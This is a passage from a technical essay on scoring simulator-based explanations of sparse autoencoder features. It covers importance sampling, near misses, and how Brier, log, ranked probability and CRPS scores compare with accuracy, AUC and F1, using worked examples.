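An evaluator can also keep the selected windows and weight each penalty by the inverse of the window's chance of selection. If the firing and silent windows are random samples of their groups, the weighted average simplifies to

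*b* × (average penalty on firing windows) + (1 − *b*) × (average penalty on silent windows).

This weighting estimates the penalty on the whole corpus and restores the incentive to forecast honestly. Selection gave firing windows too much influence, and the weights reduce that influence by the same factor.

In a test with 50 firing and 20 silent passages and a base rate of 0.2%, each silent passage must be weighted about 1,250 times as heavily as a firing one. Earlier SAE work mostly used a much milder weighting, balanced accuracy, which gives the two groups equal total weight, so each of EleutherAI's silent passages counts 2.5 times as much as a firing one. Balanced accuracy therefore estimates accuracy in a hypothetical corpus where the unit fires in half of all passages.

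Weighting cannot correct for passages that had no chance of being selected. If the test includes only the 20 passages that activate the unit most strongly, it leaves out weak activations, however the evaluator weights those 20.

The other drawback is noise. In the "stop" example with 50 firing and 50 silent windows, each silent window contributes 2% of the weighted score. The literal reader's true penalty is 0.0080, but the estimate is 0 if none of the 50 silent windows contains "stop" (67% of the time), 0.020 if exactly one does (27%), and at least 0.040 otherwise. The estimate is therefore right on average but never close to the true value, and most evaluators would give the worst of the three forecasts a perfect score.

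The estimate is noisiest when a few windows have most of the weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of this, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 98 of 100 windows have weight 1 and the other two have weight 100, the effective sample size is 298² ÷ 20,098, or about 4.4, so the 100 simulator answers are about as informative as four or five equally weighted ones. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate less noisy but biases it.

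### Near misses

Much of the noise in the "stop" example arises because the sample includes important silent windows only by chance. An evaluator can search for them instead. A *near miss* is a silent window that resembles a firing one, such as a passage that contains the key word but does not activate the unit.

Suppose the evaluator draws 25 silent windows with "stop" and 25 without it. The first group makes up 0.8% of the corpus and the second 99%, shares that a simple text search can measure. Weighted by these shares, the literal reader's penalty is 0.0080 in every sample. But each of the 25 silent windows without "stop" now carries about 4% of the total weight. If the simulator wrongly forecasts 100% on one of them, the estimate rises by 0.04, five times the literal reader's whole penalty. The sample of silent windows without "stop" should therefore be large, even if that means using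 a simulator that needs less compute.

Key words are not the only way to find near misses. EleutherAI proposed using windows where a different feature fires, if the two features have similar *decoder directions*, the patterns they add when the SAE rebuilds the model's internal state. Delisle and Tan measured how much harder such windows are. They had two language models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B, write explanations and test each other's. The testing model read an explanation and an excerpt, and the score was the AUROC of its log odds of "yes" over "no". For randomly chosen features from ordinary SAEs on eight models, with Qwen explaining and Mistral testing, the results were:

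| Model | Random silent excerpts | Excerpts where a similar feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The explanations for Gemma-2-9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2 when the negatives are random, but the two sets score the same when the negatives are harder. Scores also fell on all eight models when the explainer and the tester swapped roles, though by less. The share of firing windows can't explain the drop, because AUROC compares firing with silent windows regardless of how many there are of each. The explanations were less able to separate a feature from its neighbors than from random text.

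A language model can also write near misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) prompts a model with texts that activate a feature, asks for similar ones, and measures how often the feature fires on them. The new texts that don't activate the feature are near misses. The explanation may be inaccurate, or the feature may fail to fire on text that belongs to its concept. The forecast is wrong either way, but the cause determines whether to rewrite the explanation or retrain the SAE. Generated near misses also have no frequency in any corpus, so the evaluator can't weight them and should report their results separately.

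When comparing two explanations, the evaluator should pool the near misses found for both. If the evaluator tests each explanation only on windows containing its own key words, the two scores come from different tests. All windows also need to be the same length and cropped in the same way, since Chen showed that the way a passage is cropped can reveal whether the unit activates.

### Letting a cheap model choose the cases

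Near misses and weights are both part of a more general method called importance sampling. The evaluator samples most heavily from the cases that contribute most to the final score, then uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues used this method to reduce the cost of human ratings for neurons in vision models. They published a first version in 2025 and a revised one, *Beyond Top Activations*, in 2026.

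They wanted to measure the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across 50,000 ImageNet images. Labeling every image for one neuron and one explanation would cost about $600. A small uniform sample is cheaper, but it may contain no images of a rare concept, which would make the correlation impossible to estimate. The best sampling probability for an image is proportional to the size of its contribution to the correlation. That contribution depends on a label the raters haven't supplied yet, so the team estimated the label with SigLIP, the image-text model they also used for one of their priors.

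In the 2026 version, 80% of the sampling probability follows this estimate and 20% is uniform. The uniform part gives every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no image can have more than five times the weight it would have under uniform sampling. The 2025 version instead added a small constant to the estimated contributions, which allowed much larger weights. The gain from guided sampling was largest for concepts that SigLIP recognizes well and nearly vanished for those where SigLIP did little better than chance.

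Raters in the revised study were wrong about 23% of the time, against 13% in the smaller 2025 trial. The revised study tested ten neurons, with 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image, and checked the answers against ImageNet's labels. With a 23% error rate and the new prior of 5%, the concept is only 66% likely to be present even when all three of three raters answer "yes".

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
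|---|---|---|
| Rater error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from Bayesian aggregation | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Images and raters per explanation | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
| Cost of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs | $720, down from $108,000 | $2,160, down from about $90,000 |

The 2026 figures are the better guide because they are based on more neurons. They show a combined saving of about 40-fold instead of 150-fold. The final cost is higher partly because the team chose to buy three times as many ratings per explanation.

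When an evaluator combines the two techniques, guided sampling makes the concept more common among the rated images than in the full set, so a single prior for all images should match the concept's frequency in the sample. A mismatch has little effect on a correlation, which ignores the overall scale of the labels, but it would matter for a proper scoring rule.

The same method should work on text, although the savings measured on images may not carry over. For SAE features, the evaluator already knows the activations and needs to make fewer simulator calls. A small simulator could forecast every window in a large corpus, and the evaluator could then sample windows in proportion to the penalties on those forecasts, with 20% of the sample drawn uniformly. The sample would contain many near misses, because the penalty is large when the small simulator expects the unit to fire and it does not.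 Mistakes that only the large simulator makes would appear mainly in the uniform part, which must be large enough to include them.

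## Scoring whether the unit fires

After choosing and weighting the windows, the evaluator needs a formula that turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The two most popular formulas for yes-or-no events are the Brier score and the log score. Both are proper, but they can rank two explanations differently. The scores now common in interpretability can also produce a different ranking from either of them.

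### The two penalties

Let *q* be the forecast probability that the unit fires in a window.

| | Penalty if the unit fires | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (1 − *q*)² | *q*² |
| Log score | −ln *q* | −ln(1 − *q*) |

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the log penalty is measured in nats. A forecast of 100% for a window where the unit fires gets a penalty of 0 under both rules.

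Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the first rule at the US Weather Bureau to stop forecasters from "hedging", or choosing the forecast that would score well instead of the one they believed. In his example, a forecaster gave ten probabilities of rain and it rained three times. The forecaster's penalty was 0.19, while a forecast of 30% every time would have received 0.42. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice what the table's formula gives.

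The log score is the same as the cross-entropy loss. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

### Why honest forecasts do best

Suppose the unit really fires with probability *p* and the forecaster announces *q*. The expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

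The forecaster cannot change the last term. The squared term is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest forecast has the lowest expected penalty.

The expected log penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). Its slope as *q* changes is

(*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)).

The slope is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the lowest point is again at *q* = *p*. No other forecast does equally well, which makes the rule *strictly* proper in Gneiting and Raftery's terms.

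Under plain distance, by contrast, the best forecast for any unit that fires less than half the time is always 0%.

### Confident errors and rare events

The two rules differ most when a unit fires after a forecaster gave it almost no chance.

| Forecast for a window where the unit fires | Brier penalty | Log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
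| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

If the unit fires, lowering the forecast from 1% to 0.01% doubles the log penalty but raises the Brier penalty by only 2%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who thinks a firing is very unlikely loses almost nothing by forecasting 0%.

The difference between the Brier and log scores matters for units because most of them fire rarely. If a unit fires in 20 of 10,000 windows, forecasting the base rate of 0.2% for every window gives a Brier total of 19.96 and a log total of 144.3. A forecast of 0.01% is too low by a factor of 20, but its Brier total is only slightly worse, at 20.00, while its log total rises to 185.2. The Brier score barely changes because it depends on the absolute size of the error, which is only 0.19 percentage points. The log score depends much more on the ratio between the forecast and the truth when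 probabilities are small.

Whether small probabilities deserve this much attention is a matter of judgment. A single mistaken certainty makes the average log penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts are. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the log score makes a mistaken zero "an unforgivable sin". It also gives an example from a contest to predict solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better average Brier penalty than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite log penalty, compared with 0.587 for Dublin's.

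### The "stop" example in full

The feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows how the rules can disagree even without infinite penalties. Take 10,000 windows with the same proportions as before:

- 12 contain "don't stop", and the unit fires in all of them.
- 8 contain "won't stop", and the unit fires in all of them.
- 80 contain "stop" in other contexts, and the unit doesn't fire.
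- 9,900 do not contain "stop", and the unit doesn't fire.

The broad explanation is "fires on *stop*". Its cautious reader forecasts 20% for the 100 windows with the word and 0% for the rest. The narrow explanation is "fires on *stop* after *don't*". Its reader forecasts 100% for the 12 matching windows and about 0.08% (8/9,988) for each of the rest, to allow for some firings outside the explanation. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

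| | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, firing windows | 20 × 0.8² = 12.80 | 8 × 0.9992² = 7.99 |
| Brier, silent windows | 80 × 0.2² = 3.20 | 9,980 × 0.0008² = 0.01 |
| **Brier total** | **16.0** | **8.0** |
| Log, firing windows | 20 × 1.609 = 32.19 | 8 × 7.130 = 57.04 |
| Log, silent windows | 80 × 0.223 = 17.85 | 9,980 × 0.0008 = 8.00 |
| **Log total (nats)** | **50.0** | **65.0** |

The narrow explanation has half the Brier penalty of the broad one, but its log penalty is 30% higher. Nearly all of the narrow reader's log penalty comes from the eight "won't stop" windows. Each has a log penalty of 7.13 nats, more than four times the broad reader's penalty for any firing. The Brier penalty for each of these windows can be at most 1, not much more than the broad reader's 0.64 for each of 20 firings.

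If the broad reader is overconfident and forecasts 90% instead of 20% for windows with "stop", the Brier total becomes 20 × 0.1² + 80 × 0.9² = 65.0 and the log total becomes 186.3. Both totals are worse than those from forecasting the base rate for every window.

### Why two proper rules disagree

The disagreement is easier to understand if we imagine a user who reviews every window whose forecast is above some threshold *θ*. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed firing is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the user should review any window with more than a 1 in 11 chance of containing a firing. In general, a user with threshold *θ* can give each false alarm a weight of *θ* and each miss a weight of 1 − *θ*.

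*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes a result with roots in the 1960s. Apart from technical exceptions, every proper penalty for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these costs over all thresholds. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing how much each threshold should count. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights them by 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), so a threshold of 0.1% counts about 250 times as much as one of 50%.

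The costs in the "stop" example are:

| Threshold | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08% | 80*θ* | 9,980*θ* |
| 0.08% to 20% | 80*θ* | 8(1 − *θ*) |
| Above 20% | 20(1 − *θ*) | 8(1 − *θ*) |

Over most of the range that matters here, the broad forecast leads to 80 false alarms and the narrow one to 8 misses. These are equally bad if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. The broad explanation is better than the narrow one for users with a lower threshold and worse for users with a higher one.

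Thresholds below 1/11 account for only 1.4 of the 8.0 points in the narrow forecast's Brier score, but for 46 of the 65 nats in its log score. The log score favors the broad explanation because it puts so much weight on these low thresholds, which represent users who want to catch nearly every firing.

A graph of the loss against the threshold, which Ehm and colleagues call a Murphy diagram, shows whether the choice of scoring rule can change which forecast is better. If one forecast has the lower loss at every threshold, it is better under every proper scoring rule. In the "stop" example the curves cross, so which explanation is better depends on the rule.

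*Proper scoring rules* (Ziegel, 2025) lists three situations in which proper rules can rank forecasts differently: small samples, poor calibration, and forecasts based on different information where neither set includes the other. The example falls under the third. The broad reader knows which windows contain "stop", and the narrow reader knows which contain "don't stop". Someone who knew both would forecast 100% for the 12 "don't stop" windows, 8/88 for the other 88 windows with "stop", and 0% elsewhere. That forecast has a Brier total of 7.3 and a log total of 26.8, better than both explanations under both rules. Ziegel also gives the general theorem that extra information never worsens the expected penalty under a proper rule if forecasters make ideal use of what they know.

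When the Brier and log scores rank two explanations differently, it is worth checking whether each contains something the other lacks, because a merged explanation may score better than both.

### Accuracy and the tornado forecasts

Detection and fuzzing tests usually produce yes-or-no verdicts instead of probabilities, and several scores exist for such verdicts. In the following table, the broad reader answers yes to every window with "stop", and the narrow reader answers yes to every window with "don't stop". The last column is for a reader who always forecasts 0%.

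| | Broad, 20% | Broad, 90% | Narrow | Never fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier total | 16.0 | 65.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Log total (nats) | 50.0 | 186.3 | 65.0 | infinite |
| Accuracy | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.92% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last four scores stay the same when the broad reader's forecast rises from 20% to 90%, although the Brier total quadruples. An evaluator who reports only those four scores can't tell a careful simulator from a badly overconfident one.

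Accuracy, the share of correct answers, has a further problem that meteorologists discovered in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story. Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps predicted whether tornadoes would occur in 18 districts and published success rates above 95%. Murphy pools the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
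| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Only 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts were correct, and forecasting a tornado lowers accuracy when the forecast is more likely to be wrong than right. The forecasts were still useful because they predicted more than half of the tornadoes.

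The broad explanation has the same problem. Answering yes to every "stop" is right 20 times and wrong 80 times, so it is less accurate than "never fires". Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is rarely realistic. Its survey, which used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, found that more than half of the papers at two of the conferences used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used the log score.

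### Balanced accuracy, AUC and F1

Balanced accuracy is a rescaled version of an old weather score. In response to Finley's tornado forecasts, the philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate (the share of non-tornado cases with a tornado forecast) from the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that were forecast). Finley's score was 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Peirce interpreted this as the share of forecasts that would have to come from an infallible forecaster, with the rest guessed at random, to produce the same results. Balanced accuracy is (1 + Peirce's score)/2, or 0.76 for Finley.

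*Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian weather research center CAWCR, points out that Peirce's score is close to the hit rate alone when the event is rare. This is because the false alarms are divided by a very large number of uneventful cases. The broad explanation causes 80 false alarms, four for every correct "yes", but they are only 0.8% of the 9,980 silent windows, so they lower its balanced accuracy by 0.004. The narrow explanation misses eight firings, which lowers its balanced accuracy by 0.20.

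Balanced accuracy treats a miss as 499 times as bad as a false alarm in this example, because there are 499 silent windows for each firing one. To get the best possible score, a simulator should therefore answer yes whenever the chance of firing is above the base rate of 0.2%, even if the unit is almost certain to stay silent. This suits someone who must not miss a firing, but few people who read a feature's label would expect the score to work that way.

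AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a random firing window gets a higher forecast than a random silent one, with ties counted as half. It equals balanced accuracy when forecasts take only two values. When they take more, AUROC is more informative because it uses the whole ranking. But if the unit rarely fires, nearly all the comparisons involve silent windows that are easy to tell from firing ones.

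AUC is also awkward to interpret as a measure of loss. Flores and colleagues explain that, for calibrated forecasts, AUC averages the loss over thresholds drawn from the forecasts themselves. It therefore compares two explanations with different forecasts under different assumptions about how bad a miss is.

F1 combines *precision*, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with *recall*, which is another name for the hit rate. It is

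2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Gilbert defined a closely related score in 1884, *v* = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses), and F1 = 2*v*/(1 + *v*). Finley's *v* was 0.228, so his F1 was 0.37. Neither formula counts correctly predicted silence, so it can't inflate the score. F1 is 0.75 for the narrow explanation and 0.33 for the broad one, because 80% of the "yes" answers from a reader using the broad explanation are wrong.

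Gilbert warned that his ratio depends on how common the event is, and F1 has the same problem. Suppose the test has equal numbers of firing windows and random silent ones. The broad explanation's false alarm rate is still 0.8%, but its precision is now about 99%, so its expected F1 is 0.996. The narrow explanation's is still 0.75, so the ranking has reversed although neither explanation has changed. The Pearson correlation behaves the same way. If a firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the correlation on all 10,000 windows is 0.77 for the narrow explanation and 0.45 for the broad one. On the balanced test, it is 0.65 for the narrow explanation and 0.99 for the broad one. This supports EleutherAI's complaint that simulation scores favor broad explanations, but the choice of passages is at least partly responsible.

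Balanced accuracy and AUC do not depend on the share of windows in which the unit fires, so they are easier to compare between tests. But for the same reason, neither measures how often a "yes" prediction will be right in ordinary text.

### How to avoid infinite penalties

The log score needs one safeguard when used on real simulators, because some of their zero probabilities are artifacts of rounding, truncation or small samples.

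The usual remedy is to set a floor, raising any forecast below it to that value, and to cap forecasts the same distance below 100%. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) kept all probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limits the penalty to about 6.9 nats. They note that this also reduces the penalty for overconfidence at the low end. A floor of 0.1% is far below the base rate for their questions about news events, 28.5% of which resolved "yes" in the test set, but it is above the base rate for many SAE features.

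The floor can decide which explanation wins:

| Floor | Broad total (nats) | Narrow total (nats) | Penalty for a firing forecast at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 65.0 | infinite |
| 0.0001% | 50.1 | 65.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.01% | 51.0 | 65.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.1% | 59.9 | 65.3 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 149.5 | 137.3 | 4.6 |

With a floor of 1%, the broad reader loses a little on each of the 9,900 windows without "stop", and these losses add up to almost 100 nats. The narrow reader loses a similar amount. But the floor also greatly reduces the penalty for the eight missed firings, so the narrow explanation now scores better. A floor has to be well below the base rate to avoid this.

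A very low floor has the opposite problem. Suppose the unit also fires in a few windows that don't contain "stop". The narrow reader gave those windows a 0.08% chance of firing and loses 7.1 nats on each, while the floor sets the broad reader's loss. Three such windows would put the narrow explanation ahead with a floor of 0.0001%, and one would be enough with a floor of one in a trillion.

The best floor is the rate at which the unit actually fires in windows where the forecast was 0%, because the log score is proper and the floor serves as the forecast for those windows. The evaluator can estimate this rate on separate text. If the unit fires *k* times in *n* such windows, a common estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is never zero. With no firings in 9,900 windows, it is about 0.01%. An evaluator comparing explanations should use the same procedure for all of them and fix it before looking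 at the test outcomes.

Another option is to mix each forecast with the base rate, for instance 99% of the forecast plus 1% of the base rate. In the example, this turns 0% into 0.002% and gives totals of 50.2 and 65.2. Mixing never adds more than 0.01 nats to the penalty for a window. It also keeps forecasts in their original order, whereas a floor makes all forecasts below it equal, so forecasters gain nothing from distinguishing between them. Unlike a floor, however, mixing creates a slight incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who knew about the mixing and believed in a 20% chance would do best to announce 20.2%.

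Neither method is a remedy for missing forecasts. For those, the evaluator should repeat the query or report the window as missing.

### Which rule to use

The Brier score is the safer default for comparing two explanations of the same unit. It needs no floor, and one odd answer from the simulator can add at most 1 to an unweighted total. It is also better when the simulator's small probabilities are unreliable, as they are when a chat model states whole percentages. But it barely distinguishes a forecast of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, so it is a poor measure of how well a reader can predict the unit's rare firings outside the situations the explanation describes.

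The log score suits people who care about those firings, such as someone searching a large body of text for every case in which a unit linked to dangerous requests fires. Such a person has a low threshold, so the log score's weights are closer to what they need. The log score requires a simulator whose small probabilities are meaningful, such as a model whose token probabilities the evaluator can read directly. The log penalty can also be read as an amount of information, which is useful for measuring skill.

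The evaluator should report scores under both rules where possible. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does this for weather forecasts and mentions AUC as a complement. If both rules favor the same explanation, the choice of rule matters less. If they don't, the evaluator should plot the loss against the threshold and state which explanation is better for which users.

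For users who know roughly what their threshold is, Flores and colleagues developed versions of the Brier and log scores that average the loss over a limited range of thresholds. In the "stop" example, the broad explanation does better for thresholds between 1% and 5%, with an average loss of 2.4 compared with 7.8 for the narrow one. Between 5% and 20%, the narrow explanation does better, with an average loss of 7.0 compared with 10.0.

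Other users have a fixed amount of time and will read only the windows with the highest forecasts, say the top 50. Flores and colleagues recommend precision among those windows if their number is known, and AUC if it varies. Calibration matters little here because only the order of the forecasts affects what the user reads.

If the simulator gives only yes-or-no answers, it is worth reporting the hit rate and the false alarm rate separately. Together with the base rate *b*, they determine the precision in ordinary text:

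*b* × hit rate / (*b* × hit rate + (1 − *b*) × false alarm rate).

For the broad explanation this is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.008), or 20%, which is far more informative than a balanced accuracy of 0.996.

The choice of scoring rule seems to matter less for training a simulator than for grading one. Turtel and colleagues trained the same language model on 7,076 forecasting questions with five proper rules as the reward, then tested it on 965 others. Training with the Brier score lowered the average Brier penalty from 0.186 to 0.1648, and training with the log score lowered it to 0.1653. The log-trained model was somewhat better calibrated. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so these small differences could be due to chance. The questions were also about news events with much higher base rates than most units have, and the results might differ for units that fire once in thousands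 of windows.

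## Scoring how strongly the unit fires

The yes-or-no scores treat every firing alike, whether the activation is 0.1 or 50. Scoring strength is harder because many activations are exactly zero and the positive ones have a long tail. Daily rainfall in a dry climate has a similar distribution, with many dry days, some drizzle and an occasional downpour. Meteorologists have scoring rules for forecasts that combine a large chance of exactly zero with a range of positive amounts, and these rules also work for activations.

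### Mean or median

Many simulators give a single number for each token or window. Which number is best depends on the score.

Suppose the "stop" feature fires in 20% of the windows that contain "stop", always with an activation of 5. A reader who knows this has to predict one activation for each such window. Predicting the mean, 0.2 × 5 = 1, gives the lowest average squared error, while predicting the median, 0, gives the lowest average absolute error.

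OpenAI's released code has a score of each kind, both stored in neuron-explainer's *explanations.py*. *R²* is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the real activations. *Absolute deviation explained* is one minus the mean absolute error divided by the mean absolute activation. On windows with "stop", they rank the two forecasts in opposite orders:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | R² | Mean absolute error | Absolute deviation explained |
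|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 5 | −0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 (the mean) | 4 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

Whenever the chance of firing is below 50%, the median activation is 0, so a simulator maximizes its expected absolute deviation explained by forecasting 0. Accuracy has the same problem for yes-or-no forecasts.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows that absolute error can favor a constant forecast over the true mean. He simulated 100,000 daily values of an asset that was usually worth little but sometimes spiked. A "statistician" knew the true mean for each day and forecast it, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although the statistician did much better on squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. A third forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge but forecast the median, got an absolute error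 of 0.86.

Gneiting concludes that evaluators should tell forecasters in advance either which score they will use or which summary of the forecast distribution they want. Simulator prompts often do neither. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* includes the instruction to "predict how strongly the feature would activate" but doesn't specify whether a 20% chance of a strong activation should be reported as a low number or a zero. OpenAI's original simulator avoids this ambiguity because its code computes the mean from the stored probabilities, so squared error is the appropriate score.

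### The ranked probability score

A simulator that gives a probability for each level from 0 to 10 doesn't have to choose a summary. The *ranked probability score* (RPS) grades the whole set of probabilities. For each level *k* from 0 to 9, let *F*ₖ be the forecast probability that the activation is at level *k* or below, and let *o*ₖ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Then

RPS = (*F*₀ − *o*₀)² + (*F*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*F*₉ − *o*₉)².

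Each term is a Brier penalty for one yes-or-no question. The first term scores the forecast of whether the unit reaches level 1, the second scores the forecast of whether it reaches level 2, and so on. Since each term is proper, so is the sum.

Earlier, positions A and B had the same mean level of 0.95. At A, the simulator gave 90% to level 0 and 5% each to levels 9 and 10. At B, it gave 5% to level 0 and 95% to level 1. The RPS tells them apart:

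| Real level | RPS, position A | RPS, position B | Squared error of the mean, both positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 8.19 | 9.00 | 81.90 |

The log score could also grade the eleven probabilities, but it uses only the probability of the level that occurred. If the real level is 10, it gives the same infinite penalty to a forecaster who was certain of level 9 and to one who was certain of level 0. The RPS gives the first a penalty of 1 and the second a penalty of 10. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software library, makes the same argument for using the RPS when categories have an order.

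The RPS can also handle the zero probabilities that OpenAI's code creates when it drops levels outside the top 15 tokens, because no term can exceed 1. Anyone with stored simulations can compute it without a floor. Users who care mostly about whether the unit fires can give the first term more weight, and the score stays proper as long as they fix the weights beforehand.

The evaluator must also convert the real activations to levels. If the unit's maximum is an outlier, setting level 10 there would round most firings down to level 0. One solution is to set level 10 at a high percentile of the positive activations on other text and count anything above it as 10.

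### The continuous ranked probability score

With forecasts of the raw activation, the evaluator can ask the same yes-or-no question at every possible threshold instead of at ten. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up the Brier penalties over all thresholds. If *F*(*x*) is now the forecast probability that the activation is at most *x*, including the chance of zero, and *y* is the real activation, then

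CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if *y* is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form is often easier to compute:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|.

Here *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second term keeps the rule from penalizing a forecast simply for being uncertain.

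Suppose a reader gives a window with "stop" an 80% chance of activation 0 and a 20% chance of activation 5. If the feature does not fire, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If it fires at 5, the first term is 4 and the penalty is 4 − 0.8 = 3.2. If the forecast probabilities are correct, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.8.

For a forecast of a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error. The expected penalty is 1.0 for a forecast of 0 and 1.6 for a forecast of 1. Ziegel gives a formula that explains the gaps. If *G* is the true distribution, the expected penalty of any forecast *F* is

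∫ *G*(1 − *G*) d*x* + ∫ (*F* − *G*)² d*x*.

The first part is 0.8 here, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second part is the penalty for being wrong, which is 0.2 for the forecast of 0 and 0.8 for the forecast of 1.

The CRPS is central to weather forecasting, according to Ziegel, and it suits rainfall partly because it needs no special treatment of dry days. An evaluator should give it the simulator's full predicted distribution. If only the mean is available, the CRPS will score it worse than a forecast that the unit never fires, as absolute deviation explained does.

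### A log score for a lump at zero

The log score needs some adjustment, because an activation has a real probability of being exactly 0 but only a *density*, or probability per unit of activation, at each positive value. If *p* is the forecast chance that the unit fires and *f*(*y*) is the forecast density of its activation when it does, the penalty is

- −ln(1 − *p*) if the unit is silent,
- −ln *p* − ln *f*(*y*) if it fires with activation *y*.

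This is the *censored likelihood score* that scoringrules attributes to Diks and colleagues (2011), with a weight of 1 when the activation is positive and 0 when it is zero.

The penalty separates into the ordinary yes-or-no log score and a second part, −ln *f*(*y*), that applies only when the unit fires. An evaluator can therefore report one score for whether the unit fires and another for how strongly. The CRPS does not separate in this way.

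A simulator that gives probabilities for eleven levels has no density between them, so the evaluator first has to turn the probabilities for the positive levels into a smooth density. The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a forecaster gives a unit a 20% chance of firing, with an exponential distribution of mean 5 for its activation if it fires, and the unit fires at exactly 5. The penalty is 1.61 + 2.61 = 4.22 nats. If someone multiplies the unit's activations by 10 and the forecaster adjusts to match, the density falls by a factor of 10 and the penalty rises to 6.52 nats. Rescaling adds the same amount to the penalty of every explanation of that unit, so comparisons between them don't change, but averages across units mean little.

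### When an explanation ignores strength

Now suppose the "stop" feature has an activation of 2 after "don't" and 20 after "won't". As before, out of 10,000 windows, 12 contain "don't stop", 8 contain "won't stop" and 80 contain "stop" in other contexts.

The broad explanation ("fires on *stop*") and the narrow one ("fires on *stop* after *don't*") don't specify strength, so their readers use the default suggested earlier, the feature's usual distribution of positive activations. Here that is a 60% chance of 2 and a 40% chance of 20. A third explanation, "fires weakly on *stop* after *don't*", covers 12 windows, and its reader forecasts an activation of 2 for each. Because the feature has only two positive activation values, the log score can use probabilities instead of densities.

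| Explanation | Brier total | CRPS total | Log total, whether it fires | Log total, how strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 16.0 | 164.5 | 50.0 | 13.5 |
| Narrow | 8.0 | 194.5 | 65.0 | 13.5 |
| Narrow, with "weakly" | 8.0 | 159.9 | 65.0 | 7.3 |

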